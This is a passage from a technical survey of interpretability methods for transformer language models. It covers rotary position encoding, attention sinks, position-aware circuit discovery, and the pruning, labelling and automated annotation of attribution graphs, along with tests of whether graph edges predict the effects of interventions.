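Gopalakrishnan and colleagues object that RoPE entangles "what" and "where", because a feature can change φ and thereby the distance at which a match is strongest. They trained small models to find the letter a given number of places to the left or right of another letter in a string. The models reached 11% accuracy with RoPE and 95% with PoPE, a variant in which content affects the strength of a match but not the distance at which it is strongest. The difference on ordinary text was much smaller. At 774 million parameters, the largest size tested, PoPE lowered perplexity, a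 measure of prediction error, from 15.85 to 15.45.

Because token content and position are entangled, a label in a graph may hold only at some distances. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) gives the example of a RoPE head that prefers one token over another at even positions and reverses the preference at odd ones. A preliminary look at the Pythia models could not rule out such behaviour.

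### How pair strengths vary with distance

A toy experiment shows how training can sort features among the planes. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained one head with five planes on sequences of 16 tokens. The fastest plane completed a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest every 251. The head had to respond to three pairs of features with the same strength at every distance, and to a fourth pair with a strength that rose and fell at the speed of the second-fastest plane.

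After training, the fourth pair was in the second-fastest plane and the other three in the slower ones. Every plane rotates, but the slowest turns by only about 21 degrees over 15 tokens, so its cosine stays above 0.93. The fourth pair's wave matched one plane exactly by design, so features in language models may not separate as neatly.

The same paper tests a related idea on real models. If a head's features line up with the singular vectors of W_QK, which ACC++ uses as candidate signals, a few of those vectors should account for most of the head's attention. For heads that help name the recipient of an object, one to four were typically enough in Pythia-160M. A few were also enough in most cases in GPT-2, which has no rotation. Attention therefore seems to have a sparse structure with or without rotation, although these tests did not cover the planes themselves.

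In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured how pair strengths vary with distance in a trained four-layer RoPE language model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, and used these pieces as nodes. Training favours splits in which only a few pieces matter on any given input and the others can be removed in any combination without changing the output much. The method, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches for the combinations of removals that change the output most and trains against them.

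A piece of the query matrix and a piece of the key matrix form a pair, much like two features. For head h and distance τ, their interaction strength is

strength = u_QᵀR_τu_K

where u_Q and u_K are the directions the two pieces write in that head, scaled by the size of the directions they read, and R_τ is the rotation for distance τ. The researchers also adjust the signs to match the pieces' typical activations. In layer 1, only 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces were in regular use, which makes 720 pairs, far fewer than an SAE dictionary gives.

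For some pairs, the strength changed greatly with distance, in a few cases from positive to negative. For others it hardly changed, so only the content of the two tokens mattered. The researchers standardised the strengths within each head, so a negative value means that a pair is below the head's average, not necessarily that it lowers the score.

The effect of distance on a connection can depend on the key piece. One query piece, active on 97% of tokens, connects to a key piece that is active on almost every token. This connection is strongest at short distances and weak or negative further back. The same query piece also connects to a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and that connection is strongest further back. The first pair makes heads attend to recent tokens, and the second makes them attend to the last boundary in the text. One head attends to boundaries many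 tokens back, while others attend to boundaries only a few tokens back. A single number for either pair would hide how the connection varies with distance and between heads.

### Previous-token heads

A previous-token head produces edges at every position from features of one token to features of the next, including "the previous token was …" features. The edge from the first "Aunt" to the "last token was Aunt" feature at "Sally" fits this pattern, but the analysis of the feature pairs behind it left out position, so we can't tell how much the one-token distance contributed.

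Attention to recent tokens can be spread across several heads. In the model of Bushnaq and colleagues, one head in layer 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others put a smaller but substantial share there. Removing the always-active query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all these heads, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect. The heads seem to read largely different parts of the residual stream, although the evidence for this is weak. In a graph, several head loadings could therefore have the same explanation on the QK side while each head moves different information.

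The positional scheme affects how a model builds previous-token heads. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) measured how strongly each head's W_QK acts like a rotation, using the imaginary share of its eigenvalues, and ranked the heads within each of seven models. The table shows the median rank of the five strongest previous-token heads in each model, where 1 is the most rotational.

| Model | Positional scheme | Median rank |
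|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Learned vectors | 0.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned vectors | 0.23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned vectors | 0.14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 0.26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE on a quarter of dimensions | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on a quarter of dimensions | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE | 0.79 |

With learned position vectors, a head can find the previous token by matching neighbouring vectors, much as it matches content, whereas with RoPE it has to use the rotation. The two groups don't overlap, but the sample is small, with seven models, only one of which uses ALiBi.

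Li also tested the rotation directly by removing the part of it that distinguishes a token before the current one from a token equally far after it. In the second plane of the earlier table, this would leave 0.54 at distance 0 and 0.29 at distance 1, so the peak at the previous token would disappear. Li removed this part from one head at a time in the three RoPE models and measured the loss on an induction task. In each model, the head with the largest effect was one of the two strongest previous-token heads. Changing that head raised the loss from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410m, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama-3-8B. For at least 92% of heads, the removal changed the loss by less than 0.01.

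Induction heads attend to positions based on what previous-token heads have written there. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, Li compared the QK weights of six induction heads with the output weights of all earlier heads. The main previous-token head was the closest match for every induction head. A graph of induction should therefore contain a path with two attention steps, where the first step writes the feature that the second head's attention depends on.

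A model can learn induction without the usual rotation. Li trained two-layer RoPE models with a penalty that suppressed the directional part, and they still learned induction, though it took about 1.4 times as long. The positional scheme makes one solution easier to learn but does not rule out others.

### Attention to the first position

Many heads attend strongly to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink. It happens partly because the first token is the only one that every position can attend to, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out.

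*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how the attention sink forms in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Each head adds a learned bias to every query. The first MLP gives the first position's vector extreme values in a few coordinates, and the key weights map those coordinates onto the direction of the bias. The first position therefore gets a high score from every query, regardless of the current word.

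They tested this account on 300 short texts of ordinary language, mathematics and code. The table shows the average attention from tokens in the second half of a text to the first position, across all heads in layers 4 to 11.

| Change to the model | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 |
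| Remove the query biases | 0.251 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Remove the key weights for the three most extreme coordinates | 0.367 |
| Remove the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

Changing the position vector removes nearly all of the attention to position 1, while deleting the word there makes almost no difference. Later layers also depend on the first MLP's processed version of this vector. Swapping the processed vectors of positions 1 and 2 after that MLP reduced attention to position 1 to 0.035, while swapping the original vectors at the same point left it at 0.557. A position node deep in the graph therefore has a different direction from the position vector the model started with.

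These results help explain why the first-position feature in the LIB graph connected to most of the attention layer's outputs. Attention weights add up to one, so if the first position receives 0.563, the other positions share 0.437. Without the sink, those positions would receive the full weight, and each of their contributions would more than double. The first-position feature thus affects everything the head moves, even if the first token contributes no information of its own. An edge from this feature can reflect how much the head moves from other positions rather than information from the first token.

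In a frozen-attention graph, the routing effect disappears and only the first token's own contribution remains. That contribution is probably similar on most texts, because the vector at the first position is nearly constant after normalisation, as Sun and colleagues found. If so, it acts like another bias and carries little information about the prompt. To check such an edge, a researcher can change the first word but keep its position, as in the second row of the table. If the edge stays the same, it doesn't depend on the word.

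Researchers disagree about what the attention sink is for. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two views. One is that heads attend to the first position when no other token is relevant. The other is that the model stores information there and retrieves it later. If the second view is right, some of the edges carry meaningful information.

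*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that in models that process several kinds of input, such as sound and video, the sink's value acts as a shared bias added to the output at every token. Removing the strongest dimensions of the sink's keys suppressed attention to it and lowered the scores of two models on two benchmarks. The sink is therefore useful to these models, but this does not show that it stores information about the text, because sending the attention to other tokens could also lower the scores.

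The nodes behind the sink also differ between models. Ran-Milo and colleagues note that architectures without query biases or without learned position vectors still develop sinks. Even RoPE models can have nodes for the start of the text. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, two query pieces were mainly active right after the first token, and three key pieces mattered mostly on the first few tokens.

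### Heads that average over the context

Other heads spread their attention over a large part of the text. Gibson studied them in the first layer of GPT-2 Small by splitting each attention weight into two factors:

attention to position j = kernel(j) × content(j) / total

The kernel is the attention pattern the head would have if every token were the same, and the content factor adjusts it for the actual tokens. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to one. Normalisation mixes position and content, so the split is approximate, but for the heads studied the approximation typically misplaced only about 5% of the attention.

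Gibson found three kinds of kernel. Some heads focus on nearby tokens, some attend almost equally to the whole text, and some have a broad kernel that decays slowly with distance. The kernels depend only weakly on the current token and keep roughly the same shape throughout the text.

When a head averages over many tokens, the total varies little between similar texts. Gibson therefore estimated it from a single text and treated it as a constant for six of the slowly decaying heads. The combined effect of these heads on a neuron is then a sum in which each earlier token adds a fixed amount, weighted by the kernel. One neuron receives positive contributions from "favour", "London" and "behaviour", and negative ones from "color", "Texas" and "behavior", so it separates Commonwealth from American English. Gibson found this from the weights, even though the neuron was not active on the text used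 for the estimate.

Across the neurons selected this way, the median correlation between predicted and actual contributions was 0.95. The method was less accurate for texts with an unusual share of common words like "the". For example, it underestimated how strongly the Bible activated a neuron for religious text. It also covers only the first layer.

In an interaction graph, a broad head appears as many weak edges from most of the earlier tokens to one feature. If 200 tokens each contribute 0.01, their total is 2, but a single edge of 0.5 from another source looks fifty times stronger than any of them. Removing weak edges to make the graph readable would remove the main cause. The same problem affects the feature that counts occurrences of "games", described earlier, which belongs to one of Gibson's six heads. Instead of removing the weak edges, a graph could combine them into one edge from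 a node for the surrounding text.

### What is lost when edges are averaged over positions

Each node in an attribution graph belongs to one token, so the graph keeps positions separate. Many methods for finding a circuit over a whole dataset instead add up an edge's scores over all positions, then keep or drop the edge at every position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors this causes. The table illustrates them with invented scores.

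| Edge | Scores | Sum | Largest single effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at one position, −95 at another | 5 | 100 |
| B | 60 at one position | 60 | 60 |
| C | 10 at each of ten positions | 100 | 10 |

Edge A has the largest effect at any single position, but it ranks last when scores are summed across positions because its positive and negative scores cancel. Edge C ranks first even though its effect is never large at any one position.

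To measure how common these errors are, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 Small on the task of naming the recipient of an object. Cancellation changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% when they used the same ranking method on different data samples. Adding up scores instead of taking the largest changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% across samples.

Their own method scores each edge at each position and includes edges between positions. A source token connects to a head at the current token through three edges, which they measure by replacing the source's value, the source's key or the current token's query with its counterpart from another prompt. The key and query edges capture the routing that frozen attention leaves out, but the nodes are whole heads and layers rather than features.

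On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model has to choose a later year, the position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than the usual kind and were about as faithful to the model. These prompts all have the same number of tokens, so position 5 plays the same role in each. For prompts of varying length, the researchers label stretches of text by role and combine edges within each role. For example, "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. Language models can also write and apply these labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on labels written by people.

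Position-aware scoring has not become standard. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still makes one decision about each edge for all positions. The paper also recomputed the scores separately for each position in five models, but because positive and negative scores can cancel, this did not establish whether two circuits differed in their edges or in the positions where they used them.

The best way to combine edges depends on the connection. Averaging by distance makes sense for a previous-token head, since the source is always one token back. But the edge from "Sally" to "say Sally" spans six words in this prompt and could span sixty in another. Averaging by role would preserve this connection, which averaging by distance would split across many distances.

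## Reading a graph by hand, and attempts to automate it

Keeping every token position separate avoids the errors of averaging, but the resulting graph is far too large to read in full. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has on the order of a hundred active features per token, so a 20-token prompt gives about 2,000 feature nodes. Even though edges run only from earlier layers to later ones and never from later tokens to earlier ones, there can still be roughly a million of them. Ameisen and colleagues report that the number of edges can reach the millions even for short prompts.

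An algorithm prunes the graph first, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. A researcher must then work out what the nodes represent, which ones belong together and which paths matter. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, cite an estimate that fully annotating one graph takes one to two hours.

### How pruning works

Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes first and then the edges. Both passes rank by influence on the output, counting indirect paths as well as direct edges:

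1. Compute the path sums B from the matrix A of rescaled absolute edge weights, as described earlier. Each row belongs to a target, and B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.
2. Read each node's influence from the rows of B that belong to the logits, weighting each logit by the probability the model gives that token.
3. Keep the most influential nodes, up to about 80% of the total influence.
4. Recompute A and the influence scores for the smaller graph, multiply each edge in A by the influence of its target, and keep the strongest edges, up to about 98% of the total.

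The formula in the first step works because multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels every term except I. One matrix inversion therefore replaces a search through all the paths.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose three features contribute to the "Sally" logit, and the model is certain of this token.

| Feature | Edge to "say Sally" | Edge to logit | One-step influence | Two-step influence | Total | Share |
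|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sally" | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 42.5% |
| "Say Sally" | – | 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 37.5% |
| "Family visit" | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 20% |

The edges into "say Sally" have absolute values of 4 and 1, which become 0.8 and 0.2 in A. The edges into the logit become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The path from "Sally" through "say Sally" to the logit has a strength of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and no path has more than two edges. "Sally" and "say Sally" together account for exactly 80% of the influence, so the algorithm keeps them and drops "family visit".

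In the second pass, "Sally" supplies all the remaining input of "say Sally". The logit now gets 0.25 of its input from "Sally" and 0.75 from "say Sally". Multiplying each share by the influence of its target gives the three edges scores of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.75. Cutting the weakest edge would lose 14% of the total, so all three stay.

The "family visit" feature adds 1 to the logit directly and subtracts 1 through "say Sally", so its net effect is zero despite its score of 0.32. A higher threshold would keep it in the graph, and a reader would have to check the signs of its edges.

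With the default thresholds, pruning typically removes about 90% of nodes and 99.8% of edges. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. For long prompts, they can avoid computing the full graph by starting from the logits, repeatedly computing the inputs of the most influential nodes found so far, and stopping at a set number of nodes.

### How much a pruned graph still explains

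Two scores measure what pruning costs. Both treat error nodes as unexplained, and after pruning, the removed nodes count as errors too.

The completeness score is the share of nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the logits, traced along whole paths, that starts at input tokens rather than error nodes.

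The replacement score is stricter because losses multiply along a path. If every node gets 80% of its input from explained sources, completeness is 0.8 regardless of path length. The replacement score, however, is 0.8³, or about 0.51, if all paths have three steps, and about 0.33 if they have five. This helps explain why CLTs, which shorten paths, improve on per-layer transcoders much more in replacement score than in completeness. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", completeness was 0.80 with a CLT and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders, while the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

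The next table shows the trade-off for a prompt that asks Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer research model to complete an acronym.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 nodes lowers completeness by only 0.04, while removing the last 28 lowers it by 0.12. A graph of 27 nodes is easy to look at, but it leaves more than 40% of the weighted input to its nodes unexplained.

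Researchers can also get a smaller graph by training sparser transcoders, which have fewer active features from the start. In tests on GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that combining sparser transcoders with pruning works best. They recommend training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the graph to the desired size. They also found that better reconstruction does not guarantee a better graph. Adding a linear shortcut to per-layer transcoders lowered the reconstruction error but generally did not lower the share of influence lost to errors, possibly because the shortcut passes on errors from earlier layers.

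### Labels and supernodes

Even 55 nodes are hard to follow without labels. Features in the first and last layers are the easiest to label. Early features often respond to a particular word, and late ones often promote one, which gives labels such as "say DAG". Features in the middle layers are more abstract. To label one, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes or suppresses, and the features it connects to. They sometimes started from labels written by a language model but generally found human labels more reliable.

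They then group features with the same role into supernodes. In the prompt about the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features are active at "Digital", each responding to the word in different spellings or contexts. The acronym depends only on the word starting with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so one supernode can stand for them.

A reader who traces the graph back from "DAG" first finds "say DAG" features. These get input from features that promote individual letters in the right place, which in turn get input from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Other features mark that the text is inside an acronym and that the acronym already contains an N. The reader can then reduce a graph of thousands of nodes to a diagram of about a dozen boxes.

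Part of a feature's input may come from its own supernode, so Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edge between two supernodes as a weighted average. They average the normalised edges over the target's features, weighting each feature by the share of its input that comes from outside the target supernode. Suppose the target has two features. The first gets all its input from outside, including 0.5 from the source supernode. The second gets only 40% from outside, including 0.1 from the source. The edge between the supernodes is then (1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1)/1.4, or about 0.39, compared with a plain average of 0.3.

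Grouping features into supernodes involves judgement. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode contains features for the name "Michael", for Jordan himself and for other celebrities. It also contains a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues included this feature because its response to the name was what mattered on this prompt, but another researcher could reasonably have left it out.

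The published diagrams also leave out nodes that the model needs but that seem uninteresting, such as "this is a math problem" in an addition graph. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, so a diagram can't be assumed to be as complete as the pruned graph it was drawn from.

They also tried to form supernodes automatically by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or similar positions in the graph. No method produced all the groupings they needed, which is understandable because the right grouping depends on the prompt. The "Digital" features belong together when the task is to produce an acronym, but a prompt about capital letters might require separating them.

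### Where labels go wrong

A feature's label can be broadly right but too coarse. Ameisen and colleagues say their labels usually fall well short of explaining exactly when a feature is active and how strongly. They suspect that groups such as "harmful request" or "unknown entity" combine features that do different jobs at different depths, in which case a reader would see one step where the model takes several.

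Dictionaries often have the opposite problem and split a concept too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature was active on only some of the prompts, and larger dictionaries had even narrower features. A specific feature can also take over part of a general one, leaving, for example, a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Smaller dictionaries would have broader features but would capture less of the computation.

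Supernodes partly repair this splitting but lose some information. They also make it harder to compare prompts. If two graphs both contain a "say during" box with different features inside, a reader can't tell from the label whether the model used the same mechanism for both prompts. Ameisen and colleagues think the solution may be dictionaries that contain features at several levels of generality.

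The addition grids exposed other labelling errors besides the misread "_6 + _9" feature. Ameisen and colleagues had trouble using example texts alone to tell apart features that estimate size with different precision. Some features seemed to respond to only a few numbers because those numbers were common in the example texts. Ameisen and colleagues expect such mistakes to be much worse elsewhere, for example among dozens of similar features for refusing a request.

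Correct labels can still give the wrong overall picture. According to Lindsey and colleagues, transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure in the model. Other researchers have found evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show lookup features for combinations of digits, so a reader could label every feature accurately without noticing the helix.

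### circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia

Open-source tools now compute and draw the graphs. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a library that computes attribution graphs from a single prompt, prunes them with the algorithm above and displays them in an interactive viewer. It supports models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source work reached only 2 billion. By default, it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those account for 95% of the probability.

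In the viewer, clicking a node shows its strongest inputs and outputs and the texts that activate it. Users can pin nodes to a separate diagram, label them and group them. The Neuronpedia website offers the same functions without programming and adds labels written by a language model. Users had created more than 7,000 graphs there by the time of Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 review.

These tools save researchers from building the software themselves, but reading a graph takes about as long as before. Hanna and colleagues call labelling and grouping "highly manual processes".

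A simple rule can replace much of this work when researchers know what they are looking for. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* examined whether Qwen3 models choose between "a" and "an" by planning the word that follows, such as "accountant". The researchers labelled a subset of the graphs by hand and found features for the planned word. They then defined a planning feature as one that is active on the last token of the prompt and either promotes the planned word or contains it in at least five of its ten strongest example texts. The rule found much the same features as the manual search and could run on every example. But it finds only planning features, and the researchers had to read enough graphs by hand to learn that these existed.

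### Probe prompting

Probe prompting, first released in November 2025, forms and names supernodes without anyone specifying in advance what to look for. A label based on one prompt is often ambiguous. A feature active at "is" in "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", for example, could respond to the word "is" or promote the next word. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) have a language model write four or five related prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and record how the feature responds to each.

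Fixed rules then sort the features into four roles:

- features for one particular word
- features for a family of related words
- features for a relationship, which are weakly active over much of the text
- "say X" features, which are active just before the word they promote

The example feature's activation peaked at "is", "as" and "the", but always shortly before "capital", so its label became "Say (capital)". Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Researchers can trace each decision to a threshold and change that threshold.

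For the Dallas prompt, the method grouped 458 of the 1,182 features in Gemma 2 2B's graph into eight supernodes. The table compares this result with a diagram that people made of the same prompt.

| | Probe prompting | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 458 | 21 |
| Supernodes | 8 | 5 |
| Completeness | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Replacement score | 0.53 | 0.30 |

The automatic version explains more, as expected with over twenty times as many features, but the human version reaches a completeness of 0.70 with only 21. This suggests that people are still much better at picking out the few features that matter.

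To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the supernodes for another state and amplified those for Texas, to see whether the model would answer "Austin". This worked for 40 of the other 49 states with the automatic groups, 38 with the human ones and none with random features. Nobody had labelled the other states' graphs by hand, so the automatic method supplied the features to suppress in both cases, and the comparison covers only the Texas groups.

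They then swapped answers in four kinds of question, each requiring two steps of recall.

| Question | Swaps tried | Success, labelled groups | Success, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a certain character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

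The labelled groups also did better than the graph's most influential features in all four domains, so their success doesn't come only from changing important nodes. However, a swap counted as successful if it worked with any of seven combinations of groups, and the researchers searched for a suitable strength. The low rate for paintings could be due to the grouping, the graph or the dictionary.

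Probe prompting takes 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on a single GPU, including computing the graph, while reading a graph by hand takes a person roughly two hours. It removes most of the manual labelling and grouping for simple factual questions in English. Researchers still have to interpret the connections between the groups, and its rules would need work for other kinds of text. The rules depend on a list of 87 English function words, which Birardi and Paulo report did not transfer well to French.

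### Grouping by causes and effects

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that the texts that activate a feature often don't show its role, because the feature may depend on much earlier words or affect an output several tokens later. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found that the eight preceding tokens explained neurons' activations well only in the first three layers.

Their method gives each neuron an attribution profile made up of two lists of numbers. One list records how much each input token contributes to the neuron, and the other how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token. To compare two neurons on a prompt, the researchers compute the cosine similarity of each pair of lists and set negative values to zero. They then take the harmonic mean of the two results, a and b, which is 2ab/(a + b).

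Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.3 therefore get a combined score of 0.45. If two neurons have opposed outputs, their score is zero, however similar their inputs are. This keeps neurons that promote an answer apart from neurons that suppress it. A clustering algorithm then divides the neurons into groups using the scores averaged over many prompts.

On questions about state capitals, with 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had completely opposed effects on the output, compared with 14 to 20% for standard clustering of the same profiles. But the groups were not clearly separated. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer members are to their own group than to the nearest other group, was only 0.07, rising to 0.19 with 64 groups. A researcher still has to choose the number of groups, and the low scores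 suggest that there is no obvious choice.

ADAG also writes the labels. One language model proposes a description of a group, and another uses it to predict the group's profile. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Over eight groups, input labels averaged 0.77 when a model wrote them and 0.78 when people did. Output labels averaged 0.81 and 0.65, respectively. The test favours the automatic labels, because the pipeline generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Even so, the automatic input label for "say Austin" scored 0.44, against 0.67 for the human one.

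The method can be useful beyond textbook examples. Arora and colleagues used it to find groups of neurons behind a jailbreak that made Llama give harmful medical advice, and could steer the model using those groups. The method automates grouping and labelling for a whole set of prompts at once, but a researcher has to assemble a suitable set and interpret the result.

### Language models as readers

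Patel and colleagues tried a simpler approach, in which GPT-5 mini describes every feature in a pruned graph using five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into supernodes. The model first groups the 50 most influential features, adds the others in batches, and finally merges or removes groups that seem redundant or irrelevant. Processing a graph with 40 to 80 features costs about five cents, and one with 585 features costs about 60 cents.

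They compared the results with 15 human-annotated graphs of Gemma 2 2B. In one test, a language model received the description of a supernode and had to choose which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a feature in it. In the other, it had to find the five of ten texts that activate a feature in the supernode.

| Grouping | Finding the feature | Finding the texts | Features grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
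| By people | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The automatic method's advantage in the first test is probably weak evidence that its groups are better. The method sorts features by their written descriptions, and the test uses the same kind of descriptions. People may have grouped features for reasons the descriptions don't mention. In the second test, which uses actual texts, the automatic and human groups are about equally good.

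On 100 questions about capitals, the method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97. It missed a relevant feature in two of the others, and in the third the pruned graph contained no relevant feature. The test favours the method, because the language model is also given the question and can infer which state or country to expect. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known mechanism, and Ameisen and colleagues found a similar problem with their own labels.

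The method ignores the edges between features, as well as their layers and token positions. It produces the boxes of the diagram but doesn't trace how one leads to another, so it does less of a reader's job than one might expect for the cost. It could still help readers choose which graphs to study. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were. Of the ten most promising, they found two interesting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". River features were active before the text had mentioned water, and the model went on to write "of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead.

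Annotating those graphs by hand would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours. But the researchers pruned them to the nodes with the top 40% of influence, half the usual share. They also did not report how many interesting graphs the filter missed.

Other systems also write explanations. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes an interface that adds AI-written explanations to a circuit graph and shows users a check of their faithfulness. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), a research agent studies each attention head or MLP in a circuit separately, and a language model then groups these components by function. The components are much coarser than features, so there are fewer to describe.

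*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest towards replacing the human reader. A user asks a question in ordinary language, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features, and a team of AI agents follows the graph over several steps to answer it. The agents can also change transcoder features to test an idea. They need no special training, only written instructions and tools for each task. Tan and colleagues say that experts would need hours to do the same analysis by hand.

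On three safety-related tasks, the system did as well as or better than simpler, task-specific methods that don't use the graph. If the agents answer correctly, the user may not have to read the graph. Where they only match the simpler methods, however, the graph adds little accuracy, and its main benefit would be an explanation that someone can check.

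## Whether the edges predict what interventions do

The edges in an attribution graph describe a replacement model that uses transcoders in place of the original MLPs. With the reconstruction errors added back, this model matches the original exactly on the prompt, but it may reach the same output by different steps. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a graph's connections match those the original model uses. Researchers test it by changing a feature in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions.

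### Changing a feature in the original model

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the graph has edges from "Sally" to "say Sally" and from "say Sally" to the "Sally" logit. If these edges are right, removing the "Sally" features should weaken "say Sally" and lower the logit. To check this, researchers subtract the "Sally" features' contribution from the original model's MLP outputs, run the later layers, and use the transcoder's encoder to measure the new activation of "say Sally".

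Mazur and colleagues ran such tests on an image generator. They explain that the change has to be made in the original model, because the graph comes from the replacement model and a test on that model would agree with the graph by definition.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) complicate the test because each feature writes to several layers. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and the output of layer 2 helps produce the output of layer 3. If we removed the feature's contribution at both layers while the model was running, we would count part of its effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with "constrained patching". They compute the altered MLP outputs in advance for a chosen range of layers, hold them fixed, and let only the layers after that range respond. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, so these tests don't cover changes in where heads attend.

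Under these conditions, some predictions are almost certain to hold. A direct edge depends only on the source's activation and fixed weights, so weakening the source weakens the target almost automatically. If the range ends at the target's layer, the result is guaranteed. Predictions about later steps are more informative. In the example, we would learn little from seeing "say Sally" weaken, but more from how much that lowers the logit.

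### How well the predictions hold

Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output changed. A feature's total influence over all paths predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation alone. The indirect paths in a graph therefore help predict the effect of removing a feature.

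Researchers removed the source feature in each pair and measured the relative change in the target. The Spearman correlation between this change and the source's total influence on the target was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relationship. Few pairs combined a large predicted influence with no effect, or the reverse.

Spearman correlation measures only ranking, so it can be high even when the predicted sizes are badly wrong. Predictions of 1, 2 and 3 for effects of 1, 10 and 100 would have a correlation of 1. The 0.72 is also based on absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the graph correctly predicted which features would rise and which would fall.

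A broader test applied the same change to both the original and replacement models and compared how their activations shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, since two shifts of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have an error of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

The errors grew over later layers. The predicted direction worsened gradually, but the predicted size could become wildly wrong, perhaps because the normalisation denominators were frozen. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, yet they did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. Per-layer transcoders predicted direction about as well as CLTs. Their errors were smaller after one layer, but in the largest versions they then grew slightly faster.

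All these tests add the reconstruction errors back. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model matches the model's next token 50% of the time, but that figure comes from a run without the errors added back, so it doesn't show whether individual edges are right.

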